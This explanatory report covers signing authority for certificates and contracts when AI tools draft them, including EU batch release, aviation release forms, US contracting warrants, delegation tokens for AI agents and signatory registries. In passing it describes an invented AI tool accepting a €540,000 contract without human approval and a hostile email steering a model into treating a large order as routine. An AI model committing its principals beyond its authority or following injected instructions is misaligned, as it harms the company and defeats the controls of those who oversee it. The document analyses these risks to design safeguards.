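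The Qualified Person doesn't repeat every test and can rely on other people's records, but she is still responsible for the certification. The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains responsible for the medicine. National authorities enforce her duties through administrative measures or a professional code, and may be able to suspend her. Criminal and civil liability vary by country.

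A reform of EU medicines law won't change this soon. Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had completed the last legislative step by 1 December 2026, but that most of the package applies only 24 months after it enters into force. The directive still applies until then. For veterinary medicines, the detailed rules on batch release have been directly applicable since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

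Annex 11 to the EU's good manufacturing practice guidelines, which covers computer systems, says that release software should let only Qualified Persons certify a batch and should record who did so. The annex doesn't mention AI, but an AI agent that released batches by itself would clearly breach it.

Annex 22, the proposed addition on AI, goes further by limiting which models can be used in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* explains that the draft published by PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, accepts only models that don't change in use and always give the same output for the same input. The draft would keep generative AI out of critical applications. In less critical work, qualified people would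 have to check that its output was suitable.

This exclusion may not remain in the final text. The EU's medicines agency received about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected to publish the final version by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). Many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use rather than a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing, a publisher of guidance for drug makers. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the ban and planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026. The EU annex was still a draft on 4 November.

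The draft also doesn't specifically address AI-written batch certificates. Using a language model to summarise a batch's manufacturing problems for the Qualified Person would probably count as critical, because an omission could lead her to release a bad batch. Using one to copy the batch number and expiry date onto a form is easier to defend as non-critical, although an error there could also reach a patient.

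Under the draft, a company can test a model less thoroughly if a person takes responsibility for its results. The company must then monitor that person's performance and may have to have someone review every output. In the Pharmaceutical Online article, the consultant Sachin Bhandari gives a reason to doubt that this is enough. One of his clients used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing problems, and the quality team approved each rating. The tool's training data came from a site that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it didn't find the words it relied on and rated every problem low or medium, including some that deserved a high rating. Each rating looked plausible to the quality team, and the company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of results.

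### Releasing an aircraft part

After a repair shop overhauls an airliner's fuel pump, the pump can't go back into service until someone issues a certificate of release. Sofema's *145.A.50 — Certification of maintenance* explains that, for a component, this certificate goes on a standard European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) document called EASA Form 1. The signatory certifies that the shop properly carried out the work ordered, under its approved procedures, and knows of no fault that would endanger flight safety. The signatory doesn't certify that the pump suits a particular aircraft, which the installer has to check.

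The rule reproduced in Sassofia's *EASA Part 145 Certification of Maintenance Audit EASA.145.A.50* (2021) allows only "appropriately authorised certifying staff" to certify maintenance, signing on behalf of the repair organisation. For work on whole aircraft, EASA (2023) describes these staff as having both an engineer's licence and the organisation's authorisation. For components, EU law has left the qualifications to national rules but still requires the authorisation. An engineer without it can't sign, however well qualified, but EASA guidance allows a subcontractor's employee to sign if the approved organisation has authorised her.

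In aviation, certifying staff may release work they performed themselves, whereas ISO/IEC 17065 does not let people make product certification decisions about their own work. The aviation rule puts more weight on direct knowledge of the work than on independence. An engineer who learns about the overhaul only from an AI summary lacks both that knowledge and the independence of a separate reviewer.

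If the release is false, the organisation can lose its approval and the engineer can lose her licence. The EU's grounds for suspending or revoking a licence include issuing a release without verifying that the maintenance took place. An engineer who signs an AI-completed release because every field looks right can therefore lose her licence even if the mechanics did the work properly. National law again governs criminal charges and claims for damages, and forged release documents are a separate problem.

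Under the July 2026 regulation, the European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. Software that steers an aircraft away from terrain could be such a component. An office tool that fills in Form 1 probably isn't, because it isn't part of the aircraft.

### Why can't a signature make up for a missing test?

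If the invented pump maker's laboratory never ran the pressure test, the company has no evidence that the pump can withstand the pressure, even if the head of quality has authority to sign the declaration, her electronic signature passes every check, and every field is filled in. The managing director can usually adopt an unauthorised contract afterwards, but nobody at the company can make up for a missing test by approving the declaration.

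EU product law requires the manufacturer to assess the product and assemble the technical evidence before declaring that it meets the requirements. The company would therefore have broken the rules by signing the declaration for the untested pump, even if the pump turned out to be safe and the declaration true. If the pump passes the test a month later, the company can sign a new declaration with the new date. If it fails, the company may have to recall the pumps it has sold.

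The same problem arises when the signatory is an outsider. ANAB, a US accreditation body, explains that a certifier can't do a review under ISO/IEC 17065 without full information about the evaluation. An existing certificate alone isn't enough. A Qualified Person has some discretion to certify a batch after an unexpected departure from the manufacturing process, but only if the batch meets its registered specifications, and she can't know whether it does without the laboratory result.

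A complete file can still contain false test results. A2LA, another American accreditation body, gives the example of a certifier that discovers one of its laboratories has been issuing fraudulent test reports. A decision-maker who had no part in the testing may be unable to tell such a report from a genuine one.

AI drafting can hide missing information. A clerk who can't find the number of a test report has to leave the space empty or ask someone, but a language model may fill in a number in the right format for a report that doesn't exist.

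### What may an AI tool prepare?

The table's middle column comes from the rules. The last column is inferred from the lack of any rule against what it describes. The medicines entry also reflects the draft Annex 22.

| Certificate | What a person must do | What an AI tool can probably prepare |
|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity | A named person signs for the manufacturer | Product details, and suggestions for the laws and standards to cite |
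| ISO/IEC 17065 certificate | Someone outside the evaluation decides | A list of missing evidence and the certificate's wording |
| Batch release | A Qualified Person certifies the batch | Supporting text that has no direct impact on quality or safety |
| Aircraft part release | Authorised certifying staff issue the release | Part numbers and a list of the work ordered |

The argument for this reading is that the rules regulate the signatory and the facts, and have never regulated who types the form. Manufacturers have long used clerks, templates and databases to prepare certificates. They remain responsible for a false declaration however it was prepared, so a ban on AI drafting would add little.

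That argument is convincing when the AI copies a serial number, but much less so when it summarises evidence. A clerk who types a declaration leaves the test report for the engineer to read. An engineer given an AI summary may read that instead of the report, and sign without seeing an out-of-range measurement. No rule for declarations of conformity expressly forbids signing from a summary, but doing so undermines the reason for asking someone who knows the product to sign.

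In independent certification, ISO/IEC 17065 keeps people who took part in the evaluation out of the decision, but it doesn't expressly stop a certification body from using the same AI model for both. If the model misreads a pressure curve during the evaluation, it may repeat the error in the summary it writes for the decision-maker. The evaluator and decision-maker would be different people, as the standard requires, but both could be relying on the same mistake.

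## How is authority to sign delegated, and can an AI system hold any of it?

A board can't sign every contract itself, so it gives managers some of its power through a delegation of authority. This is a recorded grant of power to approve or sign, with limits on kind, value and time.

An AI system can't hold authority to sign in the strict legal sense, because the law mostly treats it as its user's instrument. But a company may have to honour what the system sends, so it has to decide what the system may do without human approval and which person is responsible for the system.

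### The parts of a delegation

After the AI tool accepts the motor contract without approval, the invented pump maker's board writes down who may sign what:

| Signatory | Documents | Limit per document | Limit per year | May delegate further? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales manager | Sales contracts | €50,000 | €500,000 | No |
| Purchasing manager | Purchase contracts | €100,000 | €800,000 | No |
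| Commercial director | Sales and purchase contracts | €250,000 | €3 million | Yes, during absences |
| Two directors jointly | All contracts above €250,000 | None | None | No |

The board delegates authority to the people in the first column of the table. Nobody can delegate more authority than they hold, so the commercial director, whose own limit is lower, can't give a deputy a limit of €300,000 while she is on holiday. The table lists posts instead of named people, so a new sales manager can sign contracts on her first morning. A cautious board might name individuals and renew the grant when someone new arrives.

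Whether a contract falls within a per-document signing limit depends on how the company calculates its value. The motor contract costs €180,000 a year, which appears to fall within the commercial director's limit, but the three-year total is €540,000, which two directors must sign. An option for the pump maker to extend for two years at the same price would bring the total to €900,000. The US government's purchasing rules count the final anticipated value, including all options.

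The yearly limit exists because people split contracts. A sales manager who wants to sell €120,000 worth of pumps can write three contracts for €40,000 each, and each one passes the first test. The yearly limit would eventually stop her, but a rule that adds related contracts together would stop her at the second one.

A declaration of conformity has no price, so none of these amounts can limit who signs it. The board has to grant authority to sign one separately, by document type and perhaps by product.

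The grants in the table run until the end of 2027, and the board can revoke any of them sooner. Revocation ends actual authority, but a customer who has dealt with the sales manager for years may still be able to rely on her signature until somebody tells him she has left. Anyone using a delegation therefore needs a way to check whether it is still in force.

### Warrants for US government buyers

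The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the US government's main purchasing rulebook, sets out a detailed public delegation system. Two versions were in circulation in 2026. The codified text, in an edition effective from 13 March 2026, covers delegation in *Subpart 1.6*. The FAR Council, which issues the regulation, has also published a shorter model text, *FAR Overhaul*, that moves the subject to Subpart 1.4.

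Most contracting staff probably work under the shorter text, since virtually all agencies have adopted the model texts as authorised departures from the code, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The council formally proposed a revised Part 1 on 23 June 2026. By September it had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings it needs and had given no date for final rules, according to Wiley's later alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). On 9 November, an official of the White House budget office described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The June proposal would reuse the number 1.6 for rules about forms, so anyone citing "FAR 1.6" should say which version they mean.

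The core rules are the same in both. Only a contracting officer may sign a contract for the government, and only within the authority delegated to her. The agency appoints her in writing on a standard form, the Certificate of Appointment, commonly called a warrant. The form must list any limits on her authority that don't already appear in law or regulation. The agency keeps copies of current appointments and ends an appointment by letter unless the certificate provides for automatic termination. It can't end one retroactively, so losing her warrant doesn't undo the contracts she has already signed.

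Even when a contract is below the warrant's limit, the contracting officer must make sure before signing that it complies with the law, that the required clearances and approvals exist, and that funds are available.

She can also appoint a representative to monitor the technical work. The appointment has to specify the extent and duration of the representative's authority, and state that he can't delegate it and may be personally liable for unauthorised acts. The contractor gets a copy, so it knows that the representative can't change the price, the quantity or the delivery date.

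Telling the contractor matters more in government than in private business. A company can lose a dispute because its manager appeared to have authority, but the US government generally can't. In 1947 the Supreme Court ruled against Idaho farmers whose wheat crop failed after a federal insurer's local representatives wrongly told them it was insurable. The court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his authority. An Education Department rule, reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies the same principle to contracts, so the department isn't bound by people without contracting authority or by contracting officers who exceed their limits.

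The codified FAR reduces this risk to contractors by requiring agencies to make the limits on contracting officers' authority readily available to the public. The overhaul text omits that requirement, although contractors still bear the risk.

### When someone without a warrant places an order

Suppose an engineer at a federal laboratory phones a supplier and orders $40,000 worth of replacement pumps. She has no warrant, so her order is an unauthorised commitment under the FAR. There is still no binding contract after the supplier delivers the pumps and the laboratory installs them.

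An official with sufficient authority can approve the deal afterwards, which the FAR calls ratification. Under the overhaul text, the official may do so only if:

- the government accepted the goods or received a benefit;
- the official has the power to make such a contract;
- the contract would have been proper if a contracting officer had made it;
- a contracting officer finds the price fair and reasonable;
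- the contracting officer recommends payment and a lawyer agrees; and
- funds are available now and were available when the engineer phoned.

The codified version is slightly looser in places. It also covers a benefit the government has yet to receive, and it lets an agency do without the lawyer. But it adds any further limits in the agency's own procedures.

Ratification fixes only the lack of authority. If the laboratory had no money for pumps on the day of the call, the order can't be ratified using next year's budget, and the supplier has to pursue a claim another way. At the Education Department, the head of the contracting activity decides most ratification requests, though a lower-ranking chief can decide those up to $25,000. The employee responsible is subject to discipline.

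Federal limits on signing authority protect the government even when a supplier has never seen them. The pump maker can't get the same protection just by writing out warrants, because a private company's limits generally don't protect it against a supplier who hasn't seen them.

Neither FAR text mentions AI in these provisions, but both are plainly written for people. The codified version requires officials to consider a candidate's education, character and reputation. Agencies can let ordinary staff make micro-purchases, the smallest orders, without a formal warrant, but even then the delegate must be an employee or a member of the armed forces. An agency could use AI to draft a contract under these rules, but it would struggle to appoint the AI as a contracting officer.

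### Authenticated delegation

A supplier that receives an order from an AI agent, a program that can take actions such as placing orders, would like to know whose agent it is and what it may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to tell it. Their design extends the technology that lets someone use a Google account to log in to another website, or lets a calendar app read flight bookings. Applied to the pump maker, it would work like this:

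1. The purchasing manager logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms who she is. This could be the company's own login system.
2. She registers the AI agent with the provider, so that outsiders can look it up.
3. She issues a delegation token, a small signed data file that authorises the agent to do certain things for her.
4. The agent presents the token to the supplier's ordering system.
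5. The ordering system checks the token and accepts or refuses the order.

The design uses three tokens. The user's ID token identifies the purchasing manager, as in an ordinary login. The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe what the system can and can't do. The delegation token links the two by including a digest of each, so a thief who copied it couldn't simply attach it to another agent. The delegation token should also include an expiry date or an address where the supplier can check for revocation, and it can list limits on what the agent may do.

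The supplier can then check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person permitted this kind of order. If the token allows orders of up to €2,000, the supplier's software can automatically refuse one for €540,000.

These tokens alone don't show whether the purchasing manager had the authority she passed on. Her own limit is €100,000, but she could sign a token for €540,000 and its signature would still be valid. To prevent that, the pump maker would have to connect the identity provider to its delegation table, so that nobody could issue a token above their own limit.

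South and colleagues argue that a verifiable grant would reduce the need to rely on apparent authority, because the supplier could check authority instead of inferring it. That seems right if the token is accurate. If a manager has issued a token that grants too much authority, it may weaken the company's position, because the supplier can produce a signed record that the company's own system helped create. A token with a low limit strengthens the company's position because it shows the supplier that limit.

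The paper also compares its framework to the agreed security procedures in the American rules on electronic transactions, but this comparison holds only if the supplier has agreed to check tokens.

### Turning an instruction into a limit

People prefer to give instructions in ordinary language, such as "reorder the usual workshop supplies, but nothing major". A language model may interpret "major" differently from one day to the next, and a hostile email could cause it to treat a €30,000 order as routine. South and colleagues therefore consider such instructions too unreliable to serve as the only control.

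They suggest that a language model translate the instruction into precise rules, which the user reviews and corrects. For the pump maker, the rules might list three suppliers, 40 item codes and a limit of €2,000 per order. Ordinary software would enforce them, so the limit would hold even if someone tricked the model that places the orders.

The translation can also be wrong. The paper notes that a reviewer may miss a subtle error, especially in a long set of rules. It presents a design with examples, not a trial, and leaves the reliability of the translation to future work. Still, it is easier to check a list of 40 item codes for a wrong part than to predict how a model will interpret "nothing major".

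The approach suits limiting an agent's access to things that a computer can list, such as folders, suppliers and payment accounts. It suits open-ended work like negotiation less well, because no simple rule can make an agent negotiate sensibly.

### Acting for someone or logging in as her

The quickest way to give an AI agent access to a company's systems is to let it use an employee's login. If the purchasing manager lets an agent use hers, it can do everything she can, and the log records its actions under her name. The managing director then can't tell from the log whether she or the agent accepted the motor supplier's offer on Wednesday evening.

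*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes an "on behalf of" token with separate fields for the person who delegated the authority and the agent using it. The person's field is usually called "sub", and the agent's is called "act". A system that receives the token can record both, so the log would show that the drafting agent accepted the offer on behalf of the purchasing manager.

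The company can also let her sign purchases of up to €100,000 while limiting her agent to €2,000, or cut off the agent without locking her out of her email. With a shared login, it would have to change her password to cut off the agent, which might still have another way in.

The two names show that she, or someone with access to her account, authorised the agent at some point, perhaps months earlier, but not that she knew about the order. The company still needs a record of approval for the exact version of each contract.

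These tokens work best inside one company, where the same department controls the logins and the systems that check them. South considers existing standards adequate for that case but says they may not be enough when agents work across several organisations. Some agents also avoid the tokens by using a web browser as a person would, and the website may then be unable to tell the agent from the user.

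Delegation is harder still when an agent hands part of a job to another agent, which may hand part of it to a third. Each step should narrow the permission, and the system at the end of the chain should be able to verify every step back to the person who started it. If that person cancels the first agent's permission, the cancellation may not reach the others in time. South suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used. A token good for five orders of up to €2,000 each can cost the pump maker at most €10,000, even if nobody manages to revoke it. A small company could more simply forbid further delegation, as the FAR does for contracting officers' representatives.

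### Should an AI system have standing authority?

Standing authority is permission to commit the company without asking each time. One position is that an AI system should have none and should only propose commitments. It could write a motor contract and save it to a folder, but it would have no credential to sign or send anything.

The best argument for this rule is that a tool that can't send anything can't turn "Fine by me if the managing director agrees" into a €540,000 commitment. The argument against it is that it requires a person to press the button but doesn't require that person to think. A clerk who selects 60 drafts and clicks "send all" has complied, and the company has given up the speed of automation for what may be very little scrutiny.

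A more permissive position lets the tool commit the company within narrow limits that a person sets in advance. The pump maker might let it reorder seals, bolts and packaging from three suppliers, for up to €2,000 an order and €10,000 a month. South favours such preset limits, enforced by the identity system, over an approval prompt for every action. Vendors are promoting the idea too. In Coverager's *Contract Management in 2026*, Aptly, which sells software for managing signatory lists, says that AI agents need delegations with a scope, value limits, expiry conditions and a route for escalation. These requirements are sensible, although Aptly has a commercial interest in promoting them.

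With a spending band, the company knows roughly how much it can lose. Companies have accepted this kind of limited risk for decades with stock-control programs, which reorder bolts when the bin runs low. An AI system is less predictable, but a spending limit enforced outside the model works regardless of why the model placed the order.

Price is a poor measure of what a document commits a company to. A €900 order for seals could accept supplier terms that oblige the pump maker to buy all its seals from that supplier for five years. A price band is therefore safe only if the tool must also use the company's standard terms and has no authority to accept changes to them. A price band makes no sense for a declaration of conformity, which states no amount but could lead to a recall if it is false. Someone also has to monitor a monthly limit, because €10,000 of unwanted packaging every month adds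 up to €120,000 over a year.

The strictest position requires a separate human decision about every consequential document. Unlike the propose-only rule, it lets the tool send a document once a person has decided, but it forbids approving 60 drafts with one click. Its advantage is that somebody has to ask whether the company wants this contract today, or whether this declaration is true of this pump. Limits set in January can't reflect a motor supplier's financial trouble in June.

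The argument against requiring human approval is the volume of requests. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes within seconds, and argues that people who face a constant stream of requests start approving them by reflex. The evidence on whether reviewers catch errors even at a slower pace isn't reassuring either.

The volume argument is convincing for the advertising agent, but most of that agent's actions aren't contracts or certificates. If the pump maker signs 15 negotiated contracts and two declarations a week, a person can consider each of them. If it also sends out 400 small purchase orders, mostly for bolts, spending one minute on each would take six hours and 40 minutes.

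South and colleagues also discuss a compromise in which software assesses the risk of each action, lets routine ones through and sends unusual ones to a person's phone for approval. They warn that critical operations can go through without approval when the software fails to recognise them as unusual. The unapproved motor acceptance might have looked routine, since it matched the offer and went to the right supplier. A fixed rule that no tool may accept anything above €2,000 would have stopped it without any judgement about risk.

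It seems reasonable for the pump maker to give the AI system narrow authority to sign repeat orders on the company's own terms. The motor contract and every declaration each seem to need a separate human decision.

If the board gives the tool a band, it should add a row to the delegation table with a person's name beside it. That person would set the tool's limits, read the monthly list of orders and answer for its mistakes. If they leave the company, the tool's permission should end the same day unless someone else has agreed to take over.

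## How does a signatory registry work, and when is it wrong?

A delegation of authority is only useful if people can check whether it still applies when they need a signature. A signatory registry is a maintained record of who may sign what, within which limits and until when. The board's delegation table sets the rules for each post, and the registry lists who currently holds that post.

The registry only records decisions that people make elsewhere. If a board ends someone's authority on Tuesday evening and nobody updates the entry, it will be wrong on Wednesday morning.

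### What an entry needs

At the invented pump maker, the commercial director's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Anna Berg, employee 0412, identity checked against her passport |
| Role | Commercial director |
| Legal entity | The pump maker, with its company registration number |
| Document types | Sales and purchase contracts |
| Limits | €250,000 per document, €3 million per year |
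| Joint signature | Not needed within these limits |
| Start and end | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2027 |
| Source of the grant | Board resolution of 14 December 2026 |
| Status | Active |
| Version | 1 |

Each registry entry needs an employee number as well as a name, because a company may employ two people called Anna Berg. The identity check ties that number to a real person. The entry also needs the legal entity's registration number, because companies in the same group often have nearly identical names.

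The source of the grant lets a reader check the entry against the decision behind it. If a clerk types €2,500,000 instead of €250,000, all software that reads the registry will apply the wrong limit, and only the board resolution will show the mistake. An entry without a source may record only somebody's belief about who usually signs.

The end date alone doesn't show whether a signatory's authority is active, so the status field isn't redundant. The board might suspend Berg's authority in March while it investigates a complaint, even though her grant runs until December.

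Each change should create a new version and leave the old one readable. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) also take this approach in *Provable Authority*, which presents a design for their company, ChainIT. In 2031 a market inspector may ask whether the head of quality had authority to sign a declaration of conformity in 2027. If the company overwrote her entry when she retired, the registry will have no record of the authority she held then.

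People shouldn't be able to edit their own registry entries, and the AI drafting tool shouldn't be able to edit any. A tool that can only read the registry may still pick the wrong signatory, but it can't raise anyone's signing limit.

### Why not use job titles or the email directory?

A company without a registry might let its drafting tool choose a signatory by job title or from the email directory. Both usually exist already and are easy to search, but neither records who may sign what. Nothing in the title "commercial director" indicates the €250,000 limit or that Berg can't sign a declaration of conformity. Some titles are mostly courtesies, and a salesperson called "director of sales" may have no authority to sign anything.

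An email directory exists so that people can reach each other. It may include contractors, shared mailboxes and the staff of every company in the group. The IT department may keep a former employee's account open for weeks so that colleagues can read incoming orders. A manager who loses her signing authority in a reorganisation may keep her account for years.

A successful login doesn't establish authority either. South points out that a system must still decide whether an AI agent may take a particular action for a particular entity at a particular time. The system must decide the same about a manager.

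The company should choose its signatories from the registry. It should also avoid giving people titles that suggest more authority than they have, since suppliers may rely on the titles.

### What can outsiders rely on?

Outsiders usually can't see a company's internal registry. Anyone can consult a public register, and the law may protect those who rely on it, but the register covers far fewer people and gives less detail. For example, Companies House in the United Kingdom lists a company's directors but not which contracts each may sign.

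Germany's commercial register, which is free to read online, lists a company's managing directors and everyone who holds Prokura, a commercial power of attorney. The German Commercial Code fixes the scope of this power. A holder can make almost any contract that running a business involves, and can also bring lawsuits for the company. The holder needs special permission to sell or mortgage the company's land, and can't sign its annual accounts on the directors' behalf.

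Under section 50 of the Code, a company generally can't enforce limits on this power against outsiders. Suppose the pump maker is German and Berg holds Prokura that lets her sign alone. If she signs the €540,000 motor contract, the company is bound despite her €250,000 limit. German courts make an exception if the supplier knew she was misusing her power or the misuse was obvious.

A company can also grant joint Prokura, which the holder may use only together with another holder or a managing director, and the register shows this restriction. Berg's signature alone would then not be enough under the Prokura. The pump maker can therefore protect itself against outsiders by requiring a second signature, but not by setting a limit in euros. Small contracts would also need a second signature, unless the company gives Berg a separate power to sign them.

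The company also has to keep the register up to date. Prokura ends when the company revokes it, even if the register still lists it. Until the register records the revocation, section 15 of the Code prevents the company from relying on it against an outsider who didn't know about it. After publication, outsiders generally have to accept the change, but for the first 15 days an outsider is still protected if he can prove that he neither knew nor should have known about it. An outsider may also generally rely on an entry that was wrong from the start, unless he knew of the error.

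Many people with authority to sign don't appear in the register. The purchasing manager, with her €100,000 limit, would normally hold a lesser commercial authority that German companies don't register, so a supplier who doesn't find her there can't conclude that she has no power to sign. The register also doesn't show who may sign a declaration of conformity.

### Verifiable Legal Entity Identifiers

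A foreign supplier may not know where to find the German register or how to read it. One international alternative starts from the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies an organisation in any country. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the system. There were more than 3.1 million active codes on 30 June 2026, according to GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026). The codes are public, so anyone can quote the pump maker's code.

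The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, adds digital credentials that software can check. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, an organisation that has an LEI first obtains a credential for itself from an approved issuer. A person in an official role, such as chief executive, can then receive a credential that links her name and role to the organisation. Software that checks this credential can trace its digital signatures back through the issuer to GLEIF. Organisations can also use a separate type of credential for less formal roles, such as purchasing agent.

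If Berg signs with a role credential, the supplier can confirm that she is the pump maker's commercial director. A-Team Insight's *Nord vLEI Becomes First European GLEIF Qualified vLEI Issuer* lists approving contracts among the known uses. But the official role credential doesn't include her €250,000 limit, so it protects the supplier from a false title more than it protects the company from an exceeded limit. When Berg changes jobs, the company also has to get the credential revoked.

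Organisations can obtain vLEIs in late 2026, but it is hard to tell how many people hold role credentials because the 3.1 million figure counts organisations' codes. GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025* records that six issuers joined that year. NordLEI's *Global vLEI requalified as QVI under new identity* reports that the European Banking Authority ran a pilot in 2024 and 2025. NordLEI is connected to the pilot's only issuer.

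The data behind an LEI can also be out of date. Organisations have to renew their LEIs every year, but GLEIF's figures for the second quarter of 2026 appear to show an overall renewal rate of only 57.1%.

### The proposed European Business Wallet

The European Business Wallet would do more than the vLEI, but it isn't yet law. The European Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. A company could use it to store verified credentials, sign and seal documents, and exchange them with authorities and other businesses across the EU. The company could also authorise employees to use these functions on its behalf.

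The member states' governments agreed their position in June 2026. The text put to them, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would require wallet providers to automatically detect expired authorisations and over-delegation and prevent them in real time. That would help with entries the company has marked as expired, but it could hardly help with a board decision that nobody has entered.

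Under the same text, the wallet's authorisations are technical and would not create, limit or otherwise affect any power of attorney. If the pump maker removed Berg from its wallet, she could still bind the company through her Prokura. A new employee with full access to the wallet would not gain the power to sign contracts. Business registers would remain the authoritative sources for the data they hold, and the wallet would give companies a new way to present that data.

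On 7 October 2026, the European Parliament confirmed its negotiating position on the European business wallet, according to Lupa.cz's Czech-language article *Evropská podnikatelská peněženka*. The Commission and the Council want a political agreement by the end of the year, but the law would still need formal adoption after that. Under the Council's position, public bodies would not have to accept the wallets until two years after the last of the relevant detailed rules starts to apply. Businesses could choose whether to use them.

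WE BUILD, a group of companies and other organisations, is already testing the idea. Biometric Update's *WE BUILD plans next year of digital identity, business wallet pilots* (2026) reports that the group has working demonstrations of organisational identity and legal representation, and plans to extend the pilots to real businesses over the next year. The European Digital Identity Wallet, a separate scheme, is further along, and each EU member state must provide at least one wallet by 24 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026).

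### How entries go wrong

Suppose the purchasing manager resigns and the personnel department closes her payroll record, but nobody tells the person who maintains the registry. The drafting tool will keep sending her contracts. An automatic notice from the payroll system would fix this, but it wouldn't help if she moved to marketing instead, because she would still be on the payroll. Somebody would have to remember that her signing authority belonged to her old post.

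An expired delegation can stay in use even when the registry has the correct end date. This happens if the signing software reads only the status field and someone has to change "active" to "ended" by hand. The software should treat an entry as ended once its end date has passed, whatever its status. Entries for holiday deputies need particular care, because a clerk who sets up two weeks of cover may leave the end date blank.

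The registry check can also miss a contract that names the wrong company in a group. Suppose the pump maker has a sister company that sells spare parts under almost the same name, and Berg may sign only for the pump maker. If the AI tool copies the sister company's name from an old template, Berg's identity, role and limit all pass the check, but the contract names a company she can't bind. The supplier may then have to argue about which company owes it money. Comparing the names might not be enough to catch the mistake, but software can catch it by comparing the registration number in the draft with the one in Berg's entry.

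Two records can also disagree. The registry may give Berg's limit as €250,000 while the contract software's own copy gives €200,000. The newer figure isn't necessarily right, because someone could have mistyped it. The company should decide in advance which record takes precedence, and check the board resolution when they differ. In the meantime it can apply the lower limit, which may delay a contract but won't let an unauthorised one through.

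If the public register is wrong, the pump maker has to file the change there, because correcting its own registry won't solve the problem. It should also tell the suppliers who deal with the person concerned.

A registry can also wrongly leave out someone who has authority. A new director's first contract then gets delayed. One such delay does little harm, but if it keeps happening, staff may start to bypass the system and email documents directly to signatories.

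### How old may a status check be?

A registry entry that was correct when the company checked it can be wrong by the time the signatory signs. Days can pass between approval and signature, so checking the entry only at approval isn't enough.

A digitally signed delegation doesn't remove this problem, because the signature can't show that the delegation is still in force. Blackburn and colleagues would require either a live check of the delegation's status or a sufficiently recent signed record of it, depending on the risk of the transaction.

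Someone who has left the organisation can still appear authorised because their departure was reported late or because the signing software is using an old copy of the registry. Suppose the personnel department takes up to three days to report a departure, and the software copies the registry once a night. A leaver could appear authorised for almost four days. Checking the live registry would reduce that to three, because the entry would stay wrong until the departure was reported. Same-day reporting would reduce it to about two days, even with the nightly copy.

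For the pump maker, last night's copy of the registry is probably good enough for a €2,000 order of bolts. A negotiated contract or a declaration of conformity should get a live check immediately before signature, since the check takes seconds and a mistake could be expensive. If the registry is unavailable, those documents should wait.

When a document needs two signatures, the software should check each person's authority when they sign. One director might sign on Monday and leave the company on Tuesday, before the second signs on Wednesday. The law may well treat the first signature as valid, but asking a current director to replace it avoids a dispute over it.

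An AI agent's authority also needs repeated checks. South notes that a long task can outlive the token that first gave an agent access. If the system renews the token automatically, the agent may carry on for weeks under the authority of a manager who has left. The system should therefore check the manager's registry entry again at each renewal.

### Approved on 28 June, signed on 2 July

Suppose the invented pump maker wants to buy pump housings for €200,000, which is within Berg's limit. The finance director approves the final version on 28 June, and the signing software stores the result of a registry check. The next day the board decides to move Berg to the sister company and ends her delegation early. She is travelling and doesn't open the signing link until 2 July.

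| Date in 2027 | Event | Berg's registry entry |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | The finance director approves the contract | Version 1, active until 31 December |
| 29 June | The board ends her delegation early | Version 2, active until 30 June |
| 30 June | Her authority ends at midnight | Version 2, ended |
| 2 July | She signs | Version 2, ended |

The finance director's approval still covers that version of the contract, but it doesn't give Berg authority to sign it. She had no actual authority on 2 July. Writing "28 June" beside her signature wouldn't change that and would create a false record.

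Software that relied on the stored result would let her sign, because the entry it read on 28 June ran until the end of the year. Comparing the stored end date with the current date could have stopped her if her delegation had always been due to end on 30 June. But the board ended it early, so the software would have to check the registry again to detect the change.

The pump maker may still have to buy the housings. The supplier has negotiated with Berg for weeks and nobody has told it about her move, so it can argue that she had apparent authority. Its position is stronger if she held Prokura allowing her to sign alone and the register still lists her on 2 July. If the register published the revocation on 1 July, the 15-day rule might still protect the supplier, but a business may struggle to prove that it had no reason to check the register.

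A live check on 2 July would have stopped the signature, but nobody else had authority to sign the €200,000 purchase. Under the board's table, the purchasing manager can sign only up to €100,000, and two directors can sign jointly only above €250,000. The board should therefore have named a replacement when it ended Berg's delegation.

If Berg has already signed and the company still wants the housings, the board can adopt the contract and record the date it did so. It shouldn't extend her delegation retroactively in the registry, because the registry should still show that she had no authority on 2 July.

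## How does a draft reach the right signatory?

A registry can show that Anna Berg, the invented pump maker's commercial director, may sign contracts worth up to €250,000. To use that entry, someone must first work out what kind of document a draft is and how much it would commit the company to. Routing is the set of rules that then determines who must review, approve and sign the draft, and in what order.

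Ordinary software can apply such rules reliably. Getting the facts right is harder because they are in the text of the draft, and if the amount is wrong, the software picks the wrong signatory even when it applies the rule correctly.

### The routing procedure

1. Classify the document, for example as a purchase contract or a declaration of conformity. A fixed rule can do this if the draft came from a known template. Otherwise it depends on a model's reading.
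2. Extract the facts that matter: the company the document would bind, the total value, the duration and any unusual clauses. This mostly depends on a model's reading.
3. Apply the company's rules to those facts. Fixed rules can do this.
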